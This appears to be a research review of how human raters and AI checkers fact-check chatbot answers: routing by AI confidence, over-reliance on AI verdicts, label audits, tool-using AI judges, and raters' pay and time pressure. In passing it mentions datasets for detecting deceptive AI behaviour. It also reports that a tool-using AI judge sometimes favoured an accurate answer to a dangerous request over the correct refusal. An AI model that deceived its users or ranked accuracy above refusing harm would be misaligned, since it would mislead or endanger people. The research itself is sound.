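The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's question and the whole answer but judged only one sentence. In a typical example, the user asked why some lakes are green, and the rater judged the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater needed the rest of the answer to know that "these elements" meant phosphorus and nitrogen.

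The team screened the raters, who were crowdworkers, for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web in every version of the task, including the one without AI help. The experiments therefore compare AI assistance with a rater's own searching, whereas Si's comparison group had nothing to consult.

The analysis treated every label except "accurate" as "inaccurate", so a rater who found nothing about a false sentence and marked it "unsupported" got the same credit as one who found proof that it was false. Raters could also say they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the analysis scored that as a wrong answer.

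Jain and colleagues built the AI checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that skilled raters had written. It works in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim, and keep searching until there is enough to judge it.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, copied word for word, with their web addresses.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations, and give a verdict on it.
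5. Give an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

A sample report in the paper covers a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C. The AI explains that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. The explanation leaves out the usual range for fresh strawberries, which one of the quotations gives as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. A rater who reads only the explanation would not learn how much the amount varies.

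To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted reports, which left about 33 per sentence. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of reports that agreed with it as the confidence score. If 20 of 33 reports said "accurate" and 13 said "inaccurate", the rating would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score runs from 0.5 to 1. It tracked the AI's accuracy fairly well.

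### Sending people only the uncertain sentences

Without assistance, individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. The majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote. This first round took about 800 hours for some 10,200 ratings, or 4.7 minutes each, including a short tutorial.

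Although the AI was better overall, it was worse than people on the sentences it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority vote otherwise:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's accuracy | Raters' accuracy | Rating used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92.4% | Not needed | AI's |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | Raters' |

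The total accuracy is the average of the two ratings used, weighted by the number of sentences:

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%

The gain over the AI alone is 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. At the first round's pace, five ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 117 hours, or nearly four hours of rating for each additional correct label. That is a lot of time, but having people rate all 1,918 sentences took 800 hours and produced less accurate labels than the AI's own.

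The researchers picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably a little too large. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

Routing also limits how much any evidence interface can improve accuracy. About 125 of the roughly 205 remaining errors were in sentences where the AI was confident and no person checked its judgment. Even if raters had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, total accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

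### Ten versions of the rating screen

In the second round, the team divided raters into ten groups and recruited for 256 hours of work in each. One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's explanation, verdicts and confidence. The last group read two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts, like a single round of debate.

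The table compares three of these conditions on the 280 uncertain sentences. The figures are for individual raters because each sentence had too few ratings for a useful majority vote.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

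The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The explanation and verdicts made raters about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the errors cancelled most of the benefit. Quotations alone improved accuracy less when the AI was right but did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Showing raters the AI's confidence did not prevent this kind of over-reliance, even though the confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, which the screen described as low. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted raters, whether the score came with the full report or only a verdict. Raters who saw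 only a verdict also did worse, but the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Every assisted group also saw warnings that the AI could be mistaken, but these evidently didn't stop raters from following a wrong verdict when it came with reasons.

The evidence for showing quotations alone is promising but statistically weak. Quotations alone were the only form of help that significantly improved on no help (p = 0.023), but the researchers made nine such comparisons, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Quotations also weren't significantly better than search results alone, which scored 68.7%. When the researchers repeated the comparison with raters who could earn a bonus, the gain shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant.

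Quotations may have been harmless when the AI was wrong because they could still be accurate and relevant. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified each report by its final verdict, so the AI might have drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence in a "wrong" report. The checker had also learned to look for evidence on both sides. WebGPT and GopherCite, by contrast, chose quotations to support their own answers, so hiding the verdict would do less to protect raters from a one-sided selection.

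Debate produced the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, although this was not significantly different from the accuracy of raters who had no help. Raters who read both reports did not over-rely on the AI when it was wrong, but they gained nothing when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for a given side. Rahman's participants, who did benefit from debate, could question the two debaters.

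All forms of help slowed raters down. Search results alone took the longest, perhaps because raters had to find the useful passages themselves. Quotations also took much longer than no help. If quotations raise accuracy by six percentage points, each extra minute per sentence adds about 17 minutes of work for every additional correct rating.

### Practice and pay

The team reached the study's highest total accuracy, 91.3%, by giving the uncertain sentences to raters who saw search results and quotations. This was two points, or about 38 sentences, above the 89.3% from unassisted raters, but the evidence-assisted raters were also more practised. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, while the team had opened the later experiment to everyone who had taken part before.

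A third round allowed a fairer comparison, because raters in all four conditions came from the same experienced pool:

| Who rated the uncertain sentences | Help shown | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | None | 87.7% |
| First-round raters | None | 89.3% |
| Practised raters, third round | None | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, third round | Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, third round | The same, with explanation and verdicts | 89.3% |
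| Practised raters, third round | The same, with confidence added | 88.9% |

The benefit of quotations had fallen to 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help now scored 74.1%, slightly more than the less practised raters had scored with quotations. The full report with confidence now lowered individual accuracy to 70.0%. Varying the kind of help according to the AI's confidence did no better than using one kind throughout.

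There are possible explanations besides practice. Better raters may have been more likely to return, and some raters had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. People could also join more than one condition in the third round, so some of the "unassisted" raters had probably used the AI's reports before. If those raters had learned from the reports what to search for, the comparison would understate how useful quotations were.

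However, working with an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to check facts. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real. A chatbot searched the web, presented evidence and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. It improved their accuracy by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but by week four they did 15.3% worse on new items without the chatbot than they had at the start. The chatbot gave them the answer along with the evidence, which may have left them little reason to practise judging for themselves. DeepMind's raters had done some or all of their earlier work without being given a verdict.

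The bonus experiment tested whether motivation would have a similar effect to practice. Raters earned double pay for the session if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The bonus slowed them down but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Unassisted raters improved on the sentences the AI had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that extra care helped with the harder cases. But the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdicts, so they were probably not deferring to the AI only to save effort.

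### Routing on other tasks

Jain later led two studies of whether routing by AI confidence works on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions that included reading comprehension, science, web research and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. Unlike the DeepMind study, it set the thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on another. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on the 952 test questions, and adding people raised the score to just 69.3%.

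Routing could help only on the 8.9% of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. DeepMind's checker had an advantage here because its confidence came from dozens of separate searches and reports, while GPT-5-mini's was self-reported.

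Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger potential gain from combining human and AI ratings, but no reliable way to achieve it. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations with possible deception and plans for household robots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3% and people's majority votes scored 62.5%. Perfect routing, which would use whichever source was right on each item, would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of ratings. The best routing rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

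Their factual questions, which required web research, are the closest to DeepMind's task. Routing some of these questions to people raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2% by itself, and routing questions to people did not reliably improve its accuracy. A developer with access to both models would have done better to switch to Gemini than to pay raters to correct Sonnet. As AI checkers improve, ordinary raters may outperform them on too few sentences to justify the cost.

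Both studies also found that suggested answers did little to help people correct the AI. Xu's participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. In the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, raters chose from three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without the suggestions and 20.6% with them. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. They recommend next testing evidence without a verdict, which neither follow-up did.

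### From single sentences to preference ratings

DeepMind's raters never chose between two answers, so the study can't show whether better fact-checking changes preferences. The researchers also didn't train an answering system on the improved labels. Because the accuracy scores combine true and false sentences, we can't tell how much of the six-point gain from quotations came from catching more errors and how much from raising fewer false alarms.

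The routing rule could still make sentence-by-sentence checking more practical. Suppose a rater compares two 12-sentence answers, and the AI is uncertain about the same share of sentences as in the study. The rater would check three or four sentences, which would take about 16 minutes at the first round's pace, compared with nearly two hours for all 24. But 16 minutes is longer than WebGPT's raters spent on an entire comparison, and the AI would probably misjudge one or two of the sentences the rater didn't check.

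These estimates apply to general crowdworkers. Raters with expert knowledge might outperform the AI on more sentences, but the third round suggests they might gain less from its quotations.

The reference labels also limit what the study can measure. The team reviewed some of them by hand and found them very accurate. But if the fact-checkers who supplied them were wrong and the AI was right, the study counted the AI's rating as an error. Mistakes in 2% of the labels would affect about 38 sentences, which is the same size as the gap between the totals of 89.3% and 91.3%.

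## Audits of human and AI fact-checking against reference labels

Google DeepMind treated the verdicts of trained fact-checkers as correct and scored its raters against them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with much deeper knowledge of a subject can supply reliable labels. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, and AI research tools answered them with long reports. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 sentences in each.

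A sentence counted as supported only if sources backed every part of it and no equally credible source contradicted it. The students therefore had to look beyond the report's own citations, which makes "supported" closer to "true" here than it was for GopherCite. They also knew that some sentences were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full, which gave them a reason to be careful.

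### Specialists and hidden test claims

The researchers knew whether 143 of the 621 sentences were true. They made 120 of these false by adding the kinds of mistakes they had seen AI research tools make to real sentences from the reports, such as crediting a finding to the wrong study, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualifier. For instance, a sentence saying that cold speeds up staling in wheat bread could become one about all baked goods. The other 23 were true sentences that each made a narrow claim and cited a source. An AI model checked that the source supported each claim, and a person confirmed it.

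The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who marked every claim as unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. The specialists caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (73%) of these errors. The lower figure assumes they judged every true claim correctly, and the higher figure assumes they judged every true claim wrongly.

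Only 27% of the other sentences in the test were unsupported, so specialists who caught 53% of false claims and approved every true one would label about 87% of those sentences correctly. The 39% figure therefore doesn't mean that specialists mislabel 39% of ordinary sentences.

### Letting AI checkers challenge the labels

In three later rounds, AI checkers judged the same sentences. When a checker disagreed with the current label, the specialist read its reasons and decided whether to change the label. The researchers warned the specialists that their own judgments and the AI's could be wrong, but didn't tell them how good each checker was.

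| Round | AI checker | Specialists' accuracy on hidden claims | Sentences to review | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The audits took about half as long as the original labelling. The whole project, including 323 sentences that the researchers' own team labelled, took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per sentence.

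The paper also reports how verdicts on the hidden claims changed, and the totals match the first audit. The specialists' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% on the 104 claims the AI got right and fell from 59% to 49% on the 39 it got wrong. Si and Jain found the same kind of over-reliance, but here the gains far outweighed the losses. The specialists abandoned only 4 of the 23 correct verdicts that the AI disputed, and after the audit they were more accurate than they had been before it and more accurate than the AI (73%).

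They may have resisted bad advice because they knew the subject, or because they had already worked out an answer. Rahman's participants had also answered first, yet only about half of those who were right kept their answer when a single AI adviser argued against it. So expertise seems the more likely explanation, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

No group reviewed its own labels without an AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. The procedure also usually leaves mistakes shared by the specialist and the AI in the data, because the specialist reviews only disagreements. In the first audit, both were wrong about 16 hidden claims, and none of those labels improved.

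If Huang and colleagues had treated the specialists' first labels as correct, a perfect AI checker would have scored only 60.8% on the hidden claims. They therefore publish the reasons for each label and let later checkers challenge it.

They also found doubtful labels in older datasets by re-examining cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the existing label. In ExpertQA, whose labels came from experts, it disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels tested. The researchers considered 14 of those 90 sentences impossible to fact-check and gave 30 of the rest to specialists, without showing them the label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict. The specialists reached the same verdict as DeepFact-Eval on 28. They could use AI tools, so they may have shared some of its mistakes.

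The AI did less well on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Of 29 disputed labels, 12 didn't match the evidence that came with them. Specialists could settle only 10 of the other 17 disputes, and they sided with the original label in 6. One of the 12 mismatched labels marked the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. Its evidence was a study that found no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene. But the study also found a rare mutation in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of other women, so it didn't support such a broad claim.

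### Better judgment or anchoring

Raters who use an evidence interface usually have a narrower task than Huang's specialists, because they compare an answer with a passage already on the screen. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, measured how often people and GPT-4o agree on that task. TREC is a conference where research teams test search systems on shared questions. Trained judges read a sentence from a system's answer and the first passage it cited, then labelled the support as full, partial or none. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs.

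On 22 topics, the judges worked from scratch and matched GPT-4o 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label while judging, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them notice support they would have missed, or they may have accepted it instead of forming their own view. The change of topics could also explain some of the increase.

An independent person then judged 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch:

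| How the first judge worked | Independent judge agreed with GPT-4o | Agreed with the first judge | Agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| With GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

If seeing GPT-4o's labels had improved people's judgment, people should have overruled it mainly when it was wrong, and the independent judge should have sided with them much more often in the second row. The share of disputes in which the judge sided with people rose by only six points, which could easily be chance with samples of roughly 330 and 210 pairs. When people had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, the judge still sided with GPT-4o more often than with them.

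That is weak evidence for better judgment, but it doesn't establish anchoring. The independent judge checked only disagreements, so didn't review cases where a judge agreed with GPT-4o by accepting its wrong label.

The types of disagreement don't settle the question either. Cases in which GPT-4o chose partial support and the judge chose none fell from 15.1% to 8.5% of all pairs. Cases in which GPT-4o chose full support and the judge chose none barely changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%. Thakur and colleagues infer that judges accepted GPT-4o's label unless it was a mistake. But anchoring would also affect borderline cases most. A better test would recheck a random sample of the pairs on which the judge and GPT-4o agreed, using the same topics in both conditions. If anchoring were the cause, judges who saw GPT-4o's labels would share more errors with it.

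GPT-4o's success in the disputes may partly reflect how strict each judge was. Among the disputed pairs, the original judges labeled 47% as no support, GPT-4o labeled about half as partial support, and the independent judge labeled 50% as full support. A lenient independent judge would side more often with GPT-4o than with the stricter original judges.

Some human errors were unambiguous, though. The human judges overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and occasionally marked full support when the passage contained none, perhaps because they already believed the claim. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or confused similar ideas, such as police and security specialists. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1, another AI model, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the human judges. Two AI judges may therefore share errors, so their agreement is weak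 evidence that both are right.

### AI judges with search and code

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built an AI version of rating with evidence. Their system compares two answers in three steps:

1. An AI model reads each answer and decides whether fact-checking, running code or checking calculations would help.
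2. The system runs the chosen tools on each answer.
3. An AI model reads both answers with the results and picks the better one.

If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides instead.

The fact-checking tool is based on SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE splits an answer into separate facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. Wei and colleagues reported that it sometimes outperformed non-experts. Findeis and colleagues dropped SAFE's check that each fact is relevant to the question, leaving that to the final step.

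To test the tool, they generated two answers to each of 100 factual questions and inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, into one of them. The reference label favoured the unaltered answer. They used different material for maths and programming. The table shows how often GPT-4o matched the reference label when given either a simple prompt that asked for the better answer or a detailed prompt that also had it write its own answer first.

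| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| Maths problems from RewardMATH | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| Maths problems from RewardMATH | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

For factual answers, the detailed prompt alone gave most of the improvement that the tools did, and search helped much less when the judge already had that prompt. On programming tasks, the judges without tools did worse than guessing because they tended to prefer wrong solutions written by GPT-4 to correct ones from the dataset. Running the code removed that bias.

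Tools did not help everywhere. On a set of school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the tool-using judges were right only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4o already scored above 97%, the tools lowered agreement by up to nine points. They also caused small losses on general conversation and safety questions. When the right response to a dangerous request was to refuse, the system sometimes fact-checked the two answers and picked the more accurate one. Giving GPT-4o access to search and code without the three-step procedure brought no notable improvement on any dataset tested.

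Three non-experts also compared the factual answers. When they chose a winner, they matched the reference label 76.8% of the time, but they called 18% of the pairs ties. Counting each tie as half right would lower their score to about 72%. The best AI judges did better, at 81%, although the gap between 76.8% and 81% is only about four pairs in a set of 100.

The models in that study are several generations old, and SAFE's approach works less well on harder claims. Huang and colleagues ran seven AI checkers on the sentences from their research reports. The table shows three of these checkers, one of them with two models. The false alarm rates below follow directly from the published results, and the error detection rates are estimates based on those results.

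| AI checker | Accuracy | Error detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher with GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | about 20% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 75% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8% |

SAFE relies on short extracts from search results and tends to reject a claim when none of them confirms it. It caught many errors but rejected most true claims. GPT-Researcher accepted almost any claim that sources on the same topic seemed to support. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details, which costs about $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1. Checking 10 related sentences together cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

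This comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because in two of the three audits the specialists had revised the reference labels after reading its arguments. But SAFE's false alarm rate is so high that this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

People's approval of a checker is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Song, in *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, reports that people preferred a newer checker, VeriScore, to SAFE and another older tool in 93% of cases. On the DeepFact sentences, VeriScore was right 52.5% of the time, slightly less often than SAFE. The two tests used different texts, so VeriScore may work better on easier claims.

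### AI graders in developers' reports

AI developers use similar graders to measure how often their models make factual errors, and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that picked out claims from ChatGPT's answers and checked them. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

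This is the same pattern as in the TREC study, but the card doesn't report how many disputes each side won or a false alarm rate. OpenAI also settled the disputes about its own grader. The 75% agreement is also hard to apply to ordinary answers. If a person and a grader disagree about 25% of claims, one of them must have marked each of those claims false. Using this grader, OpenAI put the error rate in ChatGPT's answers between 4.5% and 12.9%, depending on the model. So either the claims used to test the grader included unusually many errors, or people rejected at least 12% of claims that the grader accepted.

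OpenAI changed the test in its later cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure errors on conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate, and their hallucination sections don't report how often graders agree with people. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), two Stanford researchers say the Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items. OpenAI's published error rate for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% around the launch, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed such changes to normal variation between test runs and to corrections. Without a recent comparison with human verdicts, outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining error rate comes from the grader.

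AI graders may also favour answers from related models. Google DeepMind (2024) used AI graders from three companies to limit this bias in FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to a supplied document, and checked the graders' agreement with human raters.

### Measuring human error with human labels

In most of these audits, when a person and an AI disagree, another person decides who is right, so errors that people tend to share can go unnoticed. If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect checker would score 90%, while one that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

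If the checker's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, and each claim is either true or false, a formula corrects for this. Let m be the checker's measured accuracy and e the share of wrong labels:

true accuracy = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, the 87.7% accuracy that Google DeepMind measured for its AI rater would become about 92% if 5% of the labels were wrong. But the formula overstates accuracy when the checker and the people who made the labels tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they trusted the same misleading source.

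Rechecking only the disagreements can also overstate an AI checker's accuracy, because it misses claims that the checker and the labels both got wrong. Suppose a checker matches the labels on 80 of 100 claims, and a reviewer sides with it on half of the 20 disagreements. Its score rises from 80% to 90%. But if the checker and the labels were both wrong about 5 of the 80 agreed claims, its true accuracy is 85%. Huang's checks of older datasets, the TREC study and OpenAI's inspection all re-examined only disagreements, so they can show that some human labels were wrong but not how accurate the AI was overall.

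Planted errors avoid much of this circularity because researchers know what they changed. But they may be easier or harder to notice than natural errors, and the unaltered text may also contain mistakes. Answer keys can be wrong too. Findeis and colleagues compared their 116 school maths problems with publicly reported errors in the dataset and found two wrong reference answers. They solved the other problems by hand and found no other errors. On the two faulty problems, their tool-using judges had consistently chosen the correct answer and lost points for it.

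## Time, pay and strain in paid fact-checking work

Huang's project took about 25 minutes per sentence because the specialists had to find sources and decide what those sources established. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe a very different task, an audit in which two specialists spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item.

### Reviewing prepared material

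The fast audit covered 20 trajectories, each a record of an AI research agent's work on one question, including its plans, searches, interim summaries and final report. Each trajectory had about 155 actions and 286 claims, so the 20 contained about 8,800 items in total. Two annotators, both with master's degrees in computer science and fact-checking experience, independently reviewed all 20.

One pass took 25–50 person-hours, which matches one person spending 10–20 seconds on each item. The two of them together therefore probably spent 50–100 hours per round. They then discussed their disagreements, and the researchers used the results to improve the automatic evaluator they were testing. Three rounds would have taken 150–300 hours, not counting the discussions.

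Zhan and colleagues don't explain the speed, but preparation probably accounts for much of it. Software had already split each trajectory into single actions and claims, and the annotators recorded their verdicts in a spreadsheet with one row per item. They judged whether the software had copied and split the record correctly, whether each action served the user's question, and whether later steps relied on earlier errors. They didn't have to check every claim against the web. The researchers tested the evaluator's judgment of factual support separately, on public datasets such as FEVER.

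The 10–20 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to find out whether a claim is true. Even with this preparation, each annotator spent between about 75 minutes and two and a half hours on one trajectory.

The annotators agreed closely before any discussion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). The share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71% in the first round to 46% in the second and 4% in the third. But the researchers had adjusted the evaluator to fix problems found in these trajectories, so it would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

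### Written instructions at Google and OpenAI

Google has shown raters evidence in its commercial rating work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task from Google's instructions in which raters saw a question, an AI answer, and several AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned raters that the answers might misrepresent the evidence or add information that wasn't in it.

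*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports on documents that gave raters deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. At the pace of Si's participants, who read retrieved paragraphs, a rater could check only one claim in three minutes. A rater given one short quotation instead would be faster.

Google asked raters to do less checking when they judged helpfulness. It told them to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In its guidelines, Google gave an example answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early, and called the error minor in the context of the question.

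That rule is sensible for a helpfulness rating if another rating records the wrong date. But a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings gets no signal that the date was wrong.

Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone and presentation. It also said the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and were only one way it promoted accuracy.

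Google later changed its rule on expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes internal guidance from December 2024 for raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Google had previously told them to skip prompts that required critical expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. Under the new rule, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content they had not agreed to review.

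One contractor objected that skipping had let someone better qualified do the rating. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that it uses their combined ratings to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would rate only what they understood.

This defence works only if the developer keeps the raters' notes. Suppose a rater who knows no medicine prefers an answer about drug doses for its clear layout, and says so in a note. If the developer keeps only the chosen and rejected answers, the rater's choice looks the same as a doctor's judgement of the dose.

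OpenAI's contractors also rate accuracy together with other qualities. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked guides to describe how hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several replies. OpenAI tells them that an excellent reply is accurate, shows an understanding of the user's intent, and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The three stages don't include a separate judgment of whether sources support the reply.

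### Raters' accounts of time and pay

Raters' own accounts are harder to verify than documents, but they give a better idea of how the rules work in practice. Six Google contract workers told Alba that over the previous year their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex. They said they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise.

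Ed Stackhouse was a rater for Appen, a company that supplied raters to Google. He told Alba that an AI system flagged people for working too slowly. In a statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union, he said that slow raters could lose access to paid work for days or weeks. Raters could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but they could also lose access if they handed back too many. If he is right, a rater who needs more time may have little choice but to guess.

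Google disputed that AI automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions.

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Sixty-nine percent had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of them said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week.

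The survey also supports raters' complaints about unfamiliar work, though less strongly than its headline figure suggests. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. In the detailed answers, 46% received such tasks several times a week or more, and another 37% received them at least once a month.

One interviewee checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. Another, who worked for the contractor Telus, said that a rater who spends 10 minutes on a five-minute task is paid for only five. At $15 an hour, the survey's median wage, that rater would earn $7.50 an hour for the task. A rater paid this way earns less per hour if they take extra time to open a second source.

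The survey probably overrepresents people with complaints, because the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks after testing the questions on union members. It covered content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI answers. Its percentages therefore can't be applied to AI raters in general.

Pay varies between programmes and seems to have risen in some of them:

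| Workers | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google raters at Appen, before 2023 | about $10–$13 | News report |
| Google raters at Appen, from January 2023 | $14–$14.50 | News report |
| Freelancer at Outlier, from 2024 | $17–$20 on most projects | One worker's account |
| US data workers, 2025 | $15 (median) | Survey |

The Appen figures come from Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). The Outlier figure comes from Nieman Lab's interview with Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who rated chatbot replies for Outlier, a Scale AI platform. She called the income "incredibly helpful" and liked returning to the work whenever she could. Many people in the union survey also valued working from home and choosing their own hours.

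Google told Alba that it does not employ these workers and that its suppliers set their pay and conditions.

Hourly rates overstate earnings when people aren't paid for the time they spend waiting for work. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours who also waited three unpaid hours would effectively earn about $13.60 an hour.

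Better pay doesn't necessarily make the job less stressful. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, interviewed four people who had trained Google's AI through Uber. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs, but their complaints included chaotic schedules and unexplained dismissals. By contrast, most responses in WebGPT's survey were positive about the work and the pay.

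### Skipped checks and fatigue

These reports suggest why raters might skip checks, but none measures how many errors get through as a result. In the union survey, "skipping" means declining a whole task, which may improve the data if a better-qualified person takes the task instead. A rater who approves an answer without reading the evidence does more harm and is harder to detect.

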